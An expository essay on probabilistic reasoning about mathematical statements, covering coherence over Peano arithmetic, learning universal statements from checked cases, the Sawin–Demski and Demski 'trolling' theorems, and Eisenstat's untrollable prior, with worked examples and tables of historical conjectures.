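Updating also cannot change probabilities of 0 and 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several completions from different starting assumptions and average them with fixed weights. Their assumptions concern empirical predicates, but arithmetical assumptions work too. For example, we could build one completion from PA plus Con(PA) and another from PA plus ¬Con(PA), with weights 0.99 and 0.01. The average gives Con(PA) probability 0.99 and is still coherent and limit computable.

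An average of finitely many completions gives probability 0 to any sentence that belongs to none of them. To avoid this, we can list all the sentences and start a completion from each, going back to PA alone if the starting sentence turns out to contradict PA. If we average these completions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every sentence consistent with PA gets positive probability, much as under the stronger Cournot condition. A prior that draws sentences at random and discards the inconsistent ones does something similar. So probabilities can be coherent and still leave doubt about every unprovable sentence, at least in the limit.

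### Why coherent probabilities are not computable

Mercier and colleagues show that if an algorithm could compute coherent probabilities to any requested accuracy, we could use it to compute a completion of PA.

We start at the root of the tree. P(s₁) and P(not s₁) add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. We compute both to increasing accuracy until the error bounds show that one is above 0, and follow that branch. Next, we compute the probabilities of the chosen sentence combined with s₂ and with "not s₂". These add up to the probability of the chosen sentence, which is positive, so at least one of them is positive, and we can find it in the same way. We repeat this step forever. We never have to establish that a probability is exactly 0, which no finite computation could do in general.

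Each finite set of choices has positive probability, so PA does not refute it. The whole infinite set of choices is therefore consistent with PA, and it contains every sentence or its negation. It is a completion of PA, and an algorithm has computed it. But then a machine could check whether a given sentence belongs to it, so its members could serve as the axioms of a consistent formal system that leaves nothing undecided. Gödel's first theorem rules this out. (Coin tosses don't help, since a randomised algorithm has probability 0 of producing a completion.)

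A shorter argument shows the impossibility without assuming additivity. Let A be any algorithm that always halts and gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1. Gödel's construction supplies a sentence s for which PA proves that s holds if and only if A's output on s is at most 1/2. PA can verify A's calculation, so it proves s if the output is at most 1/2 and refutes s otherwise. A therefore gives either a theorem at most 1/2 or a refutable sentence more than 1/2. An algorithm that computed coherent probabilities to within 1/4 would make neither error, so no such algorithm exists.

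Running A on the sentence s produces a proof or a refutation of s. A fails because it has to answer before that run is over. Giving A more time doesn't help, because a slower algorithm has its own troublesome sentence with a longer proof.

An algorithm that only approaches each probability from below cannot respect every proof either. P(s) and P(not s) add up to 1, so a lower bound on P(not s) gives an upper bound on P(s). By running the algorithm on both sentences until the bounds are close together, we could compute P(s) to any accuracy. Approximation from above fails for the same reason. Searching for proofs gives values that never fall, if each sentence has value 0 until a proof appears and 1 afterwards. But these values are not coherent, because a sentence and its negation both stay at 0 when neither is provable.

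### Is coherence in the limit useless?

Mercier and colleagues conclude that limit computable probabilities are as useless as probabilities that arithmetic cannot define. At any finite stage, nobody can tell how close the current value is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they have some guarantee about how fast their estimates converge. Conditioning on evidence does not help, because a conditional probability is a ratio of two of these probabilities and is itself only limit computable.

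They are right that there is no computable rate of convergence, since one would make the probabilities computable. Their verdict also seems fair for the construction that accepts sentences one at a time. Its guesses may change an astronomical number of times, and they may converge to certainty that PA is inconsistent.

But "useless" is too strong for limit computability in general. The policy of believing each Π1 sentence until a counterexample appears also has no rate of convergence, yet it is wrong only about false sentences whose counterexamples have not yet turned up. More importantly, a learner's current probabilities can be numbers that an algorithm has finished computing. We can then judge them by how well they predict sentences that are later proved, instead of treating them as poor estimates of the final probabilities. For example, a logical inductor's prices become coherent only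 in the limit, but traders can test them at every stage. Coherence in the limit then means that the learner eventually uses each proof, which is a weak guarantee, so the learner needs others too.

*Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, by Josiah Lopez-Wild, suggests a more general reason to relax the demand for coherence. It argues against probabilities that add up only over finite lists, on the principle that a rule no computable reasoner could follow cannot be a norm for real reasoners. It also assumes that reasoners with bounded powers should be coherent. Lopez-Wild also co-wrote the 2026 results, which, combined with his principle, count against that assumption. If "ought" implies "can", nobody ought to have coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic.

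Mercier and colleagues suggest replacing completions with "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that may be inconsistent. A reasoner with beliefs over such sets would not have to know every theorem, but would have to be certain of B after learning both A and "A implies B". This fits how people learn mathematics better than full coherence does, but the rule is not enough by itself. If the only world is the set of all sentences, every sentence has probability 1 and the rule is still satisfied. Suppose also that the reasoner gives probability 1 to every axiom, including the axioms of logic, in a system whose only rule of inference is the step from A and "A implies B" to B. Then the worlds that contain the axioms and are closed under that step have total probability 1, so every theorem again has probability 1, and no algorithm can achieve that while keeping refutable sentences at 1/2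 or below. A useful version would have to withhold certainty from some of the axioms, or apply the rule only to implications that the reasoner has considered.

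## Learning a universal statement by checking its cases

The simplest sound and computable evidence for a Π1 sentence is a list of cases that a machine has checked. A coherent reasoner is already certain of every case that passes, so they would learn nothing from the list. We therefore assume that the learner treats each result as unknown until the machine has calculated it, and then updates by Bayes' rule.

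### What a thousand passes are worth

Suppose the learner starts with probability 0.01 for "every case passes". The other 0.99 goes to a rival hypothesis on which each case passes independently with chance 0.99. If the first 1,000 cases pass, the universal hypothesis predicted this with certainty, while the rival gave it a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 0.000043. The new probability that every case passes is

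0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99^1000) ≈ 0.996.

The change comes late. After 100 passes the probability is still below 0.03, and it reaches one half only at the 458th.

These figures depend on the starting assumptions. With a prior of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, 1,000 passes raise the probability only to 0.023, but another 1,000 raise it to 0.998. The choice of rival hypothesis matters more. If each case passes with chance 0.9999 under the rival, 1,000 passes raise the probability from 0.01 to only 0.011, and the learner needs about a hundred times as many cases as before.

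Some rivals are even harder to rule out. "Every case up to 10^20 passes, and the next one fails" predicts the same results as the universal hypothesis for as long as anyone is likely to keep checking. There is one such rival for each case that could be the first to fail. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the total for failures beyond case n must shrink towards 0 as n grows. A learner who gave the universal hypothesis a positive probability will therefore approach certainty if every case passes, but how quickly depends on how he distributed the remaining probability.

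Suppose two learners both give a universal statement probability 0.5. The first thinks that if the statement is false, the first counterexample lies beyond n with probability 1/(n + 1). After checking every number up to 10^18 without finding one, he is within about 10^(−18) of certainty that the statement is true. The second thinks that if the statement is false, the first counterexample has more than d digits with probability 1/(d + 1). After checking every number of up to 18 digits, he gives the statement probability 0.95. To reach 0.99, he would have to check every number of up to 98 digits, which no computer will ever do.

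Gaifman and Snir prove that, under certain general conditions, if two learners give probability 0 to the same sentences, their probabilities will, with probability 1, approach each other as evidence accumulates. The probabilities of these two learners do approach each other, but the results so far hardly help us choose between the learners, since both expected a long run of passes about equally.

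### Priors that never learn

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession comes from a prior that gives the universal hypothesis probability 0. Laplace assumed that each case passes with the same unknown chance p, and treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n passes and no failures, the next case passes with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the next m cases all pass with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a million passes, a learner with this prior is 99.9999% sure that the next case will pass, but gives a probability of about 1/2 to the next million all passing and 0 to every case passing. That last probability stays at 0 however many cases pass, because an endless run of passes has a positive probability only if p = 1, the uniform prior gives any single value of p probability 0, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of 0.

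Carnap's inductive methods had the same consequence for infinite domains, and he defended it. An engineer who relies on a physical law, he argued, is betting that this bridge will stand, not that no bridge anywhere will ever violate the law. The defence is reasonable for bridges. It is less convincing for a mathematician, who may want the universal statement as a step towards something else. Harold Jeffreys preferred to give p = 1 a positive probability from the start. If that probability is 1/2 and the other half follows Laplace, then after n passes the universal statement itself has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). (This is the first of the two learners above, since Laplace's prior gives n passes in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1).)

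A positive prior for a true universal statement is not always enough for a learner to become sure of it by checking its cases. Suppose a learner reads a string of bits and gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses. Under the second, the odd-numbered bits are all 0 and the even-numbered bits are fair coin tosses. Suppose also that every bit is in fact 0. The first zero has probability 1/2 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so his probability that the even-numbered bits are all 0 falls to 1/3. The second zero returns it to 1/2, the third lowers it to 1/3 again, and it keeps alternating forever. Both universal statements are true of the string, but he never becomes sure of either. His probability that the next bit is 0 also never approaches 1, but alternates between 3/4 and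 2/3.

Doob's theorem, which Gong and colleagues discuss, allows this failure because the learner gave the string of all zeros probability 0. Moving 1% of his prior to that string fixes the problem, and after 20 zeros he gives it probability 0.91.

No computable prior can cover every pattern in this way. Given a computable prior, an algorithm can build an infinite string bit by bit, each time estimating the prior's probability that the next bit is 0 and choosing whichever bit looks less likely. If the estimates are accurate to within 0.1, each chosen bit has probability at most 0.6 given the bits before it. The prior therefore assigns the whole string probability 0, although a program generates it.

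Π1 sentences avoid this problem because every true one produces the same string, in which every case passes. An algorithm can apply the calculation that gave 0.996 to each Π1 sentence separately, and set the probability to 0 when a counterexample appears. This is more cautious than "believe until a counterexample appears", but like that rule, it converges to the truth on every Π1 sentence and ignores relations between sentences.

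### How conjectures have fared after checking

Mathematicians have accumulated enormous runs of passes for several universal statements, some of which are false.

| Statement | What checking has found | First counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Goldbach's conjecture | No failure up to 4 × 10^18 | None known |
| Pólya's conjecture | Fails within reach of a computer | 906,150,257 |
| Mertens' conjecture | No failure up to 10^16 | Below e^(1.59 × 10^40) |
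| π(x) is less than li(x) | No failure up to 10^19 | Below about 1.4 × 10^316 |

Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi published the Goldbach computation in 2014.

George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Brian Haselgrove proved this false in 1958 without producing a counterexample. Sherman Lehman found one in 1960, and Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest in 1980.

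Mertens' conjecture is similar but counts only numbers with no repeated prime factor. It claims that the "even" and "odd" totals up to n always differ by less than √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, but nobody has found a counterexample. The upper bound in the table dates from 2006. Later work has lowered it, but it is still far beyond the reach of any possible search.

The last row compares π(x), the number of primes up to x, with the logarithmic integral li(x), a smooth function that approximates it closely. In every computed case, li(x) is larger. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson located a reversal near 1.4 × 10^316 in 2000, and Jan Büthe later showed there is none below 10^19.

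A learner who used the rival with chance 0.99 would have become practically certain of Mertens' conjecture after a few thousand cases, although the conjecture is false. The mistake was to treat the cases as independent. The difference in Mertens' conjecture changes by at most 1 when n grows by 1, so if it is well below √n at one number, it stays well below √n for a long stretch afterward. 10¹⁶ checks therefore amount to far fewer independent trials. Failures would also be common under the rival, but they can be very rare. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated in 1994, assuming some standard conjectures, that π(x) exceeds li(x) for only about 0.00000026 of all numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale.

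Failures can be rarer than that for ordinary reasons. The claim that n^17 + 9 and (n + 1)^17 + 9 never have a common factor above 1 first fails at a 52-digit value of n. No computable rule can determine in general how far to check, since such a rule would solve the halting problem.

The 4 × 10^18 passes for Goldbach's conjecture are still meaningful evidence, because the cases also show how far the conjecture was from failing. The number 100 is a sum of two primes in 6 ways, a million in 5,402 ways, and a hundred million in 291,400 ways. The count fluctuates from one even number to the next but grows overall, and a counterexample would need it to drop to zero. Pólya's conjecture looked much weaker by this measure. The two totals it compares are equal at 586, so one more number on the wrong side would have refuted it there. A learner that records only passes and failures cannot use this difference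 between the conjectures.

The table also exaggerates the danger, because people remember conjectures that failed spectacularly. Nobody seems to have a census of universal statements that survived a billion checks, so we have no reliable failure rate to use as a prior. However, every number that anyone has checked is smaller than almost all the others. Scientists also generalise from a limited sample to a domain that may be infinite, but they can often hope that their sample is typical in the relevant respects. A sample of only the smallest numbers is untypical in size, and the behaviour of primes changes with size. I would not know how to defend the learner who was within 10^(−18) of certainty, and the one who counted digits seems closer to the historical record.

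### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Even with a perfect rule for weighing cases, a learner who becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence will come to disbelieve some true Π2 sentences. Sawin and Demski wrote up this result at a research workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report in 2014. According to its abstract, the Π2 sentences can be short and their final probabilities arbitrarily low.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) calls limit computable probabilities "approximable" and an algorithm that approaches them an "approximation scheme". P_n(s) is the learner's probability for a sentence s at stage n. The theorem applies to a learner that satisfies four assumptions.

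- An algorithm computes P_n(s) from n and s.
- For every s, the numbers P_n(s) converge to a limit P(s).
- The limits are coherent over PA.
- P(s) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence s.

For a small positive fraction ε, such as 0.01, Gödel's construction gives a sentence ψ for which PA proves that ψ holds if and only if, for every stage n, P_m(ψ) is below ε at some later stage m. A machine can check whether P_m(ψ) is below ε, so ψ is a Π2 sentence.

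Suppose ψ is false. Then after some stage N, the learner's probability for ψ never falls below ε. Let t be the sentence "P_m(ψ) is at least ε for every m after N", with the actual number in place of N. It is a true Π1 sentence, so P(t) = 1. PA proves that t implies the negation of ψ, so P(ψ) = 0. But P_m(ψ) stays at or above ε after stage N, so its limit P(ψ) is at least ε, which contradicts P(ψ) = 0.

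So ψ is true, which means the learner's probability for ψ falls below ε at infinitely many stages. Since this probability converges, its limit is at most ε. The sentence ψ is also short, because it contains little besides the learner's program and a description of ε.

A small change brings the limit down to exactly 0. Let ψ be the sentence that for every n ≥ 1 there is a stage m > n at which P_m(ψ) < 1/n. If this were false for some n, the learner's probability for ψ would be at least 1/n at every stage after n, and the same contradiction would follow.

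If ε = 0.01, as before, and the learner gives ψ and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, he is at least 99% sure that after some stage his probability for ψ never again falls below 0.01. Yet for each stage he eventually observes a later fall, so he comes to reject every stage proposed for the last fall while he remains confident that there is one. This violates the Gaifman condition for sentences one quantifier above those on which he succeeds.

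### When the assumptions contradict each other

The proof uses coherence only to ensure that a learner who is certain of t gives probability 0 to any sentence that t refutes. With full coherence, no learner can satisfy the four assumptions. *Logical Induction* states this and credits Sawin and Demski with the further result that approximable probabilities satisfying even a very weak form of coherence cannot both be certain of every true Π1 sentence and avoid unproved certainties.

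The contradiction under full coherence has a short proof. We give every sentence a verdict, initially "no". We change the verdict to "yes" whenever the learner's probability for that sentence rises above 2/3, change it to "no" whenever the probability falls below 1/3, and otherwise leave it unchanged. Because the probability converges, it can cross from one threshold to the other only finitely often, so every verdict eventually stops changing.

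Let θ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the verdict on θ is 'no' at every stage after some point". Suppose the verdict settles on "no" by stage N. Then "the verdict on θ is 'no' at every stage after N" is a true Π1 sentence. The learner becomes certain of it, and it implies θ, so his probability for θ approaches 1 and the verdict changes to "yes". Suppose instead that the verdict settles on "yes". Then he becomes certain of a Π1 sentence that refutes θ, so his probability for θ approaches 0 and the verdict changes to "no". Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the verdict never settles.

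A learner can satisfy the assumptions if we replace coherence with the one rule that the argument about ψ needs. For example, he can believe each Π1 sentence until a counterexample appears, and give probability 0 to every sentence not written in Π1 form. He never believes anything that a true Π1 sentence refutes. He is a poor learner, because he also disbelieves many theorems, but his example shows that the theorem about ψ is not vacuous.

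Soon after the result appeared, people discussing it online asked whether it was a special case of Theorem 3.7 in Gaifman and Snir's 1982 paper. Those who had looked at the paper thought it probably was not, though one said they had read only part of it. The definitions support this view, because Gaifman and Snir's probability functions assign probability 1 to every arithmetical truth from the start, so none of them could give ψ a low value. Someone may well be able to adapt one of Gaifman and Snir's proofs to get the result, but they did not prove it themselves.

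### What each way out costs

A learner has to drop at least one of the four assumptions. If he drops computable stages, he can keep the other three. The prior that Hutter and colleagues constructed satisfies the Gaifman condition, but nobody can follow the method because no algorithm can approximate the prior. *Logical Induction* cites Sawin and Demski's report for this fact. Even a learner who could consult a perfect solution to the halting problem would face the same difficulty with more complex sentences. If he became certain of every true Π2 sentence, the argument about ψ would produce a true Π3 sentence (one more alternation of "for every" and "there is") that he disbelieves.

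If a learner's probabilities need not converge, he can at least respond to Π2 sentences in a way that depends on their truth. His probability for the twin prime conjecture could jump to nearly 1 at each new pair and decline slowly towards 0 in between, so that it converges to 0 only if there are finitely many pairs. But he can never tell whether the current decline is the last, so his probability is little help to someone deciding what odds to accept today. He also has no final set of beliefs that could be coherent.

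A learner can easily give up coherence, but he then loses his ability to draw conclusions. For example, he could believe each Π1 sentence until a counterexample appears and give every other sentence probability 1/2 forever. With ε = 0.01, his ψ is false, because his probability for it never falls below 0.01. He is certain of the Π1 sentence that expresses this fact, and PA proves that it implies ¬ψ, but he still gives ψ probability 1/2.

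The remaining goal is certainty about every true Π1 sentence. This goal is natural if you think of a universal statement as a list of its cases. As Mercier and colleagues put it, to call all swans white is to call the first swan white, the second swan white, and so on, so an empiricist may think that no uncertainty should remain after every observation has been made. *Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that people have wanted from reasoning about logical facts, and proves versions of the first 12 for its algorithm, including coherence in the limit and avoidance of unproved certainty. The algorithm therefore cannot have the thirteenth, certainty in the limit about Π1 sentences whose cases all pass. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows that if a program never halts but the axioms cannot prove this, the probability a logical inductor gives to its halting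 stays positive in the limit.

No learner whose limits are coherent and approximable can keep the remaining doubt small, say below 1%, for every true Π1 sentence. The argument about θ still works if we assume only that the learner gives every true Π1 sentence a limit above 2/3, rather than a limit of 1, so some true Π1 sentence must have a limit of 2/3 or lower. Moving the argument's two thresholds towards 1/2 lowers this bound to 51%, or as close to 50% as we like.

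Still, giving up this one of the four seems to lose the least. The argument concerns a sentence about the learner's own future verdicts, and it doesn't prevent him from becoming certain of Goldbach's conjecture or Con(PA). He can also do well on individual cases without being certain of the universal statement. Garrabrant and colleagues describe approximation schemes that give the nth sentence in any quickly computable list of theorems a probability approaching 1 at stage n, even if the proofs are very long. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, its cases form such a list. Such a scheme then eventually gives the next case a high probability, as Laplace's learner does, but it need not give the conjecture itself probability 0, as he does.

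## Learning from theorems announced in any order

A learner who checks cases can take them in numerical order, but theorems have no natural order. A program searching for proofs might print short ones first, or an opponent might choose each theorem for his own purposes. The announcements are true either way. But a learner who starts with any ordinary computable prior and conditions on each theorem by Bayes' rule has no guarantee that his beliefs will settle, or that they will be the same whatever the order.

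### How to mislead someone with theorems

Suppose the learner gives Con(PA) probability 1/2. An opponent computes some distant digits of pi, picks an even one, and announces, "If PA is consistent, then this digit is even." PA proves this implication because it proves that the digit is even, and any implication with a provable conclusion is provable.

Let A be Con(PA) and B the claim about the digit. The announcement rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. This removes probability from A but not from its negation, so learning "A implies B" can never raise the probability of A. It multiplies the odds of A, P(A)/P(not A), by the probability of B given A. A learner who has not computed the digit will put that probability at 1/2, so the announcement halves the odds. If the odds start even, then after k such announcements about different digits, which the learner treats as independent,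 they are 1 to 2^k. The probability of A is then 1/(2^k + 1), which is 1/1,025 after ten announcements.

The opponent can also raise the probability of A. Announcing "If PA is inconsistent, then this digit is even" doubles the odds of A, so twenty such announcements, each about a fresh digit, raise the probability from 1/1,025 to 1,024/1,025. Then he can lower it again.

A sensible person would ignore these announcements, since the digits of pi have nothing to do with the consistency of PA. The learner also recovers if the opponent announces the digits outright. Once B is known, "A implies B" is no evidence about A, and the probability of A returns to 1/2. A commenter on *All Mathematicians are Trollable* asked whether it would help if a theorem prover always followed "x implies y" with "not x implies y". It would help here, because the two together are equivalent to y. The opponent succeeds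 because it announces less than it knows and the learner updates as if the announcement had not been selected.

### Demski's theorem

A learner could avoid this particular trick by computing the digits first, but Abram Demski's theorem shows that no amount of computing gives protection in general. The simplest version of the theorem, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, puts three conditions on the learner's prior P.

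- An algorithm can compute P to any accuracy.
- P respects propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". For example, it gives "s or not s" probability 1.
- P does not give any theorem of PA probability 0.

For any sentence A with probability strictly between 0 and 1, some list of theorems can then lower that probability as far as we like, and another can raise it as far as we like.

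The proof needs a theorem B that the learner thinks is at most about 50% likely given A. Any algorithm that always halts and assigns a number to each sentence must assign at most 1/2 to some theorem or more than 1/2 to some refutable sentence. This holds for an algorithm that approximates the learner's probability of each sentence given A. B can be the theorem in the first case and the negation of the refutable sentence, which is also a theorem, in the second. Approximation errors make the bound slightly more than 1/2, which doesn't matter. The opponent then announces "A implies B", which roughly halves the odds of A. The learner's new beliefs still satisfy the three conditions, so the opponent can find another B and do this again. To raise the probability of A, the opponent uses the same method on its negation.

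If the prior also gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, the probability of an unprovable A never reaches exactly 0 or 1, and the opponent can make it oscillate forever.

The opponent's trick depends on theorems that the learner has not yet recognised. If the learner were already certain of B, announcing "A implies B" would have no effect. But no computable learner of this kind recognises every theorem, so the opponent always has another one to use.

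The opponent doesn't have to search for suitable theorems. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, a follow-up from May 2016, shows that he can go through all the theorems of PA and announce "A implies B" for each one. After n announcements, he has multiplied the odds of A by the probability, given A, that the first n theorems are all true. If this conditional probability stayed above some positive number as n grew, the learner would give a positive probability to all the theorems of PA being true together. A randomised algorithm could then draw sentences according to the learner's beliefs and have a positive chance of producing a completion of PA, which is impossible. So the conditional probability shrinks to 0, and so does the probability of A. The learner cannot become certain of the theorems fast enough to prevent this, even if he has far more computing power than the opponent and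 guesses the pattern of announcements early on.

For the same reason, Doob's theorem gives no guarantee here. It makes an exception for data of probability 0, and any computable learner of this kind gives probability 0 to the theorems of PA all being true.

Real mathematicians rarely face such an opponent, but Demski worries mainly that the learner's own proof search might turn up theorems in a misleading order. A bad order can affect sentences that are eventually decided as well as those that stay undecided. It can make the learner nearly certain that a sentence is false shortly before he finds a proof of it.

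### Conditioning on "it is provable that"

Demski originally proved the theorem for a learner who conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t itself. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* explains why someone might want to do this. If the learner knows that another computer runs the same theorem prover as he does, its results should change his probabilities exactly as his own do. The post constructs a computable prior that respects GLS, a logic of provability that contains every sentence of the form "if s is provable, then s". An algorithm can decide what follows in GLS. A learner with this prior is certain from the start that PA does not prove "0 = 0 and not 0 = 0", which is one way of writing Con(PA), so a troll cannot change his probability for that sentence.

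Many others are not. The opponent now announces that "A implies B" is provable. For a suitable theorem B, this at least halves the odds of "PA does not refute A". Under GLS, a true sentence is never refutable, so A cannot be more probable than "PA does not refute A", and the probability of A falls too.

The prior must be computable, respect GLS and give no theorem probability 0. The opponent can then lower A's probability if the learner gives "PA refutes A" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and can raise it if the learner gives "PA proves A" such a probability. A learner already certain that A is neither provable nor refutable would be immune to this trick, though not to the earlier one. But Demski shows that some sentences meet both conditions forever, so an opponent can raise and lower their probabilities endlessly.

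In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, from June 2016, he gave up part of the motivation for this approach. He had assumed that a reasoner that approves of its own future beliefs must reach them by applying Bayes' rule to proofs. But a weaker kind of approval is enough for planning. If the reasoner learned that its future probability for s would be 0.7, it would adopt 0.7 now. This commits it to Bayes' rule only if it can predict exactly how it will react to each proof, and its later calculations may be too complicated to predict. One way to avoid trolling is therefore to learn from theorems without applying Bayes' rule to them, as logical inductors do. Sam Eisenstat found another way, which keeps Bayes' rule but changes what the learner conditions on.

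### Drawing sentences at random

Eisenstat's solution modifies a prior from Demski's 2012 paper *Logical Prior Probability*. The paper imagines building a theory by drawing sentences at random with fixed weights, which tend to be larger for shorter sentences. We discard any sentence that contradicts those already kept, and continue forever. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is ever added to the theory.

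These probabilities are coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts the earlier ones, so it is eventually included. For any other sentence, exactly one of the sentence and its negation is eventually included. But the probabilities are only limit computable, because a machine cannot in general confirm that a new sentence is consistent with the old ones. Demski's approximation spends more and more time looking for contradictions.

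Garrabrant and colleagues draw random programs instead of sentences. Each program prints a list of sentences, which they accept or reject as a whole. An infinite set of axioms, such as those of PA, can therefore be accepted together with positive probability. They used this version to prove their result about recognising quickly computable lists of theorems.

But it seems to be bad at statistics. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* considers a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. A program that predicts every toss will eventually be wrong, so the total weight of such programs shrinks exponentially as the tosses come in. A program that makes no predictions about the first million tosses can't be wrong about them, and its weight is lower only because its code must specify the number one million. Programs that have not yet made a prediction therefore come to hold most of the weight,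 and they carry no information about the coin. The post's author calls this a proof sketch with a hole, since it doesn't rule out that programs making occasional predictions could let the learner succeed, but thinks this very unlikely.

### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presented Eisenstat's solution in January 2018. It works as follows.

1. Give every sentence a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Write μ(s) for the weight of s.
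2. Draw sentences one after another according to these weights, rejecting any that contradict the earlier draws by propositional logic alone. A machine can check this with a truth table.
3. Treat the resulting sequence as the order in which somebody will announce sentences to the learner.
4. When the first announcement arrives, condition on its being the first draw. Condition on the second announcement's being the second draw, and so on.

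The probability of a sentence is again the chance that it appears somewhere in the sequence. Many of these sequences contradict PA in ways that propositional logic cannot detect, so they are a kind of "impossible world" in Mercier and colleagues' sense.

The fourth step prevents trolling. The prior satisfies all three conditions of Demski's theorem, so an opponent could still troll a learner that conditioned only on "A implies B" appearing somewhere in the sequence. Eisenstat's learner instead treats the announcement as one completed draw. The remaining draws have the same weights as before, except that they must not contradict the sentences announced so far.

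Suppose the announcements so far do not settle A by propositional logic. Then the next accepted draw is A with probability at least μ(A), because rejecting other sentences can only increase this chance. So P(A) is at least μ(A). Similarly, the next accepted draw is "not A" with probability at least μ(not A), so P(A) is at most 1 − μ(not A). Both bounds hold for any sequence of announcements that does not settle A.

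Two learners who have heard the same theorems in different orders assign the same probability to every sentence, because the future draws depend only on which sentences they must not contradict.

Showing that the probabilities converge takes more work. If the announcements eventually settle A, its probability becomes 0 or 1 and stays there. For the other case, a commenter's simplification of the original proof goes roughly as follows. For a small number ε, choose a finite list L of sentences that includes A and its negation and leaves out sentences with a total weight of less than ε × μ(A). As long as A is unsettled, the next draw is more than 1/ε times as likely to be A as to be a sentence outside L. So with probability above 1 − ε, the draws settle A before they include a sentence outside L. Until a sentence outside L is drawn, the announcements affect the draws only by limiting which combinations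 of true and false on L are possible. There are finitely many combinations, and an announcement can remove some but never restore any. After the last removal, P(A) moves by less than ε.

The argument also limits how often the learner's probabilities can change by a given amount. Suppose the ith sentence has weight 2^(−i), A is the 20th sentence and its negation is the 19th. For ε = 0.1, L can consist of the first 24 sentences, which have at most 2^24 combinations. P(A) can therefore move by 0.1 or more at most about 17 million times, even against an opponent, but nobody can compute when the last such move will come.

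If the source eventually announces every theorem of PA, the limits of the learner's probabilities are coherent over PA. Each theorem gets probability 1 when the learner hears it. If PA proves that s and t are not both true, the learner eventually hears that, and from then on his probabilities for s and t add up to his probability for "s or t". The limits depend only on which sentences the source ever announces.

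At every finite stage, an algorithm can compute the learner's probabilities to any desired accuracy. The chance that n more draws leave A unsettled is at most (1 − μ(A) − μ(not A))^n, so the algorithm can reach that accuracy by following the possible draws far enough. In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel (2018) identifies this computability as the main advance on the earlier sampling priors.

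### An example with five sentences

Let A be Con(PA), and let B be the sentence that 10^100 does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Suppose the only sentences are A, "not A", B, "not B" and "A implies B", each with weight 0.2. PA proves B and "A implies B", but the learner doesn't recognise either as a theorem until he hears it.

Suppose he first hears "A implies B". Hearing it again would change nothing, so only the other four draws matter, and they are equally likely. Drawing A makes A true. Drawing "not A" makes it false, and so does drawing "not B", because A implies B. Drawing B leaves A and "not A" equally likely. The probability of A is therefore (1 + 0 + 0 + 1/2)/4 = 0.375.

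Before any announcement, the probability of A is the average over the five possible first draws. Drawing A gives 1, "not A" gives 0, B gives 1/2 and "A implies B" gives 0.375. After "not B", the sentences A, "not A" and "A implies B" are equally likely to be the first of the three drawn, and only drawing A makes A true, so "not B" gives 1/3. The average is about 0.442.

The last column of the table gives the results if A has weight 0.3 and "not A" has weight 0.1.

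| Announced so far | P(A), equal weights | P(A), A weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.442 | 0.663 |
| "A implies B" | 0.375 | 0.563 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both, in either order | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The implication still lowers the probability of A, and B still restores it. With equal weights, the probability stays well above the floor of 0.2 and well below the ceiling of 0.8.

The final value is the weight of A divided by the combined weight of A and "not A". It would be the same if we added a thousand more numbers, each with its own versions of B and "A implies B", and then announced that none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1. The earlier learner, who compared the universal hypothesis with a rival, became almost certain after a thousand numbers passed the check. Here, the checked cases only remove the doubt that the implications introduced.

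### What the learner gives up

In the full language, the limits for unprovable sentences are harder to calculate, but they still depend on the weights. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, describes a strange consequence of Demski's prior that Paul Christiano first pointed out. Suppose the learner knows that exactly nine of ten otherwise unrelated sentences are true. We would expect the learner to give each one probability 0.9. But when the process first draws one of the ten or its negation, the two are equally likely, so the first sentence it settles is false with probability 1/2. The second is false with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/8. Sentences with large weights tend to be drawn early, so the learner gives a high probability to the exception being one of the short sentences. Hahn's own example has 10^100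 sentences, of which 90% are true. Eisenstat's prior has the same fault, because the reasoning uses only propositional logic.

A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the result, objected that the floor and ceiling don't protect much. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have weights above 0.01. For all the others, the bounds allow swings between 1% and 99%. The commenter found it especially unnatural to protect only a few members of an infinite family of similar sentences. This is a fair criticism of the bounds, but the swings must eventually stop, a guarantee that Demski's theorem rules out for an ordinary Bayesian.

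Eisenstat's learner also wrongly assigns probability 1 to its source eventually announcing either A or "not A", for every sentence A. If PA proves neither, a source that announces only theorems of PA will never announce either. Suppose A and "not A" each have a weight of one in a million. The learner gives a probability below e^(−200) to a hundred million announcements that include neither. If that happens, it still expects one of them within the next half a million announcements or so, because it has no other hypothesis about how the source works. Its probability for such an A is the probability that a source which doesn't exist would announce A before "not A".

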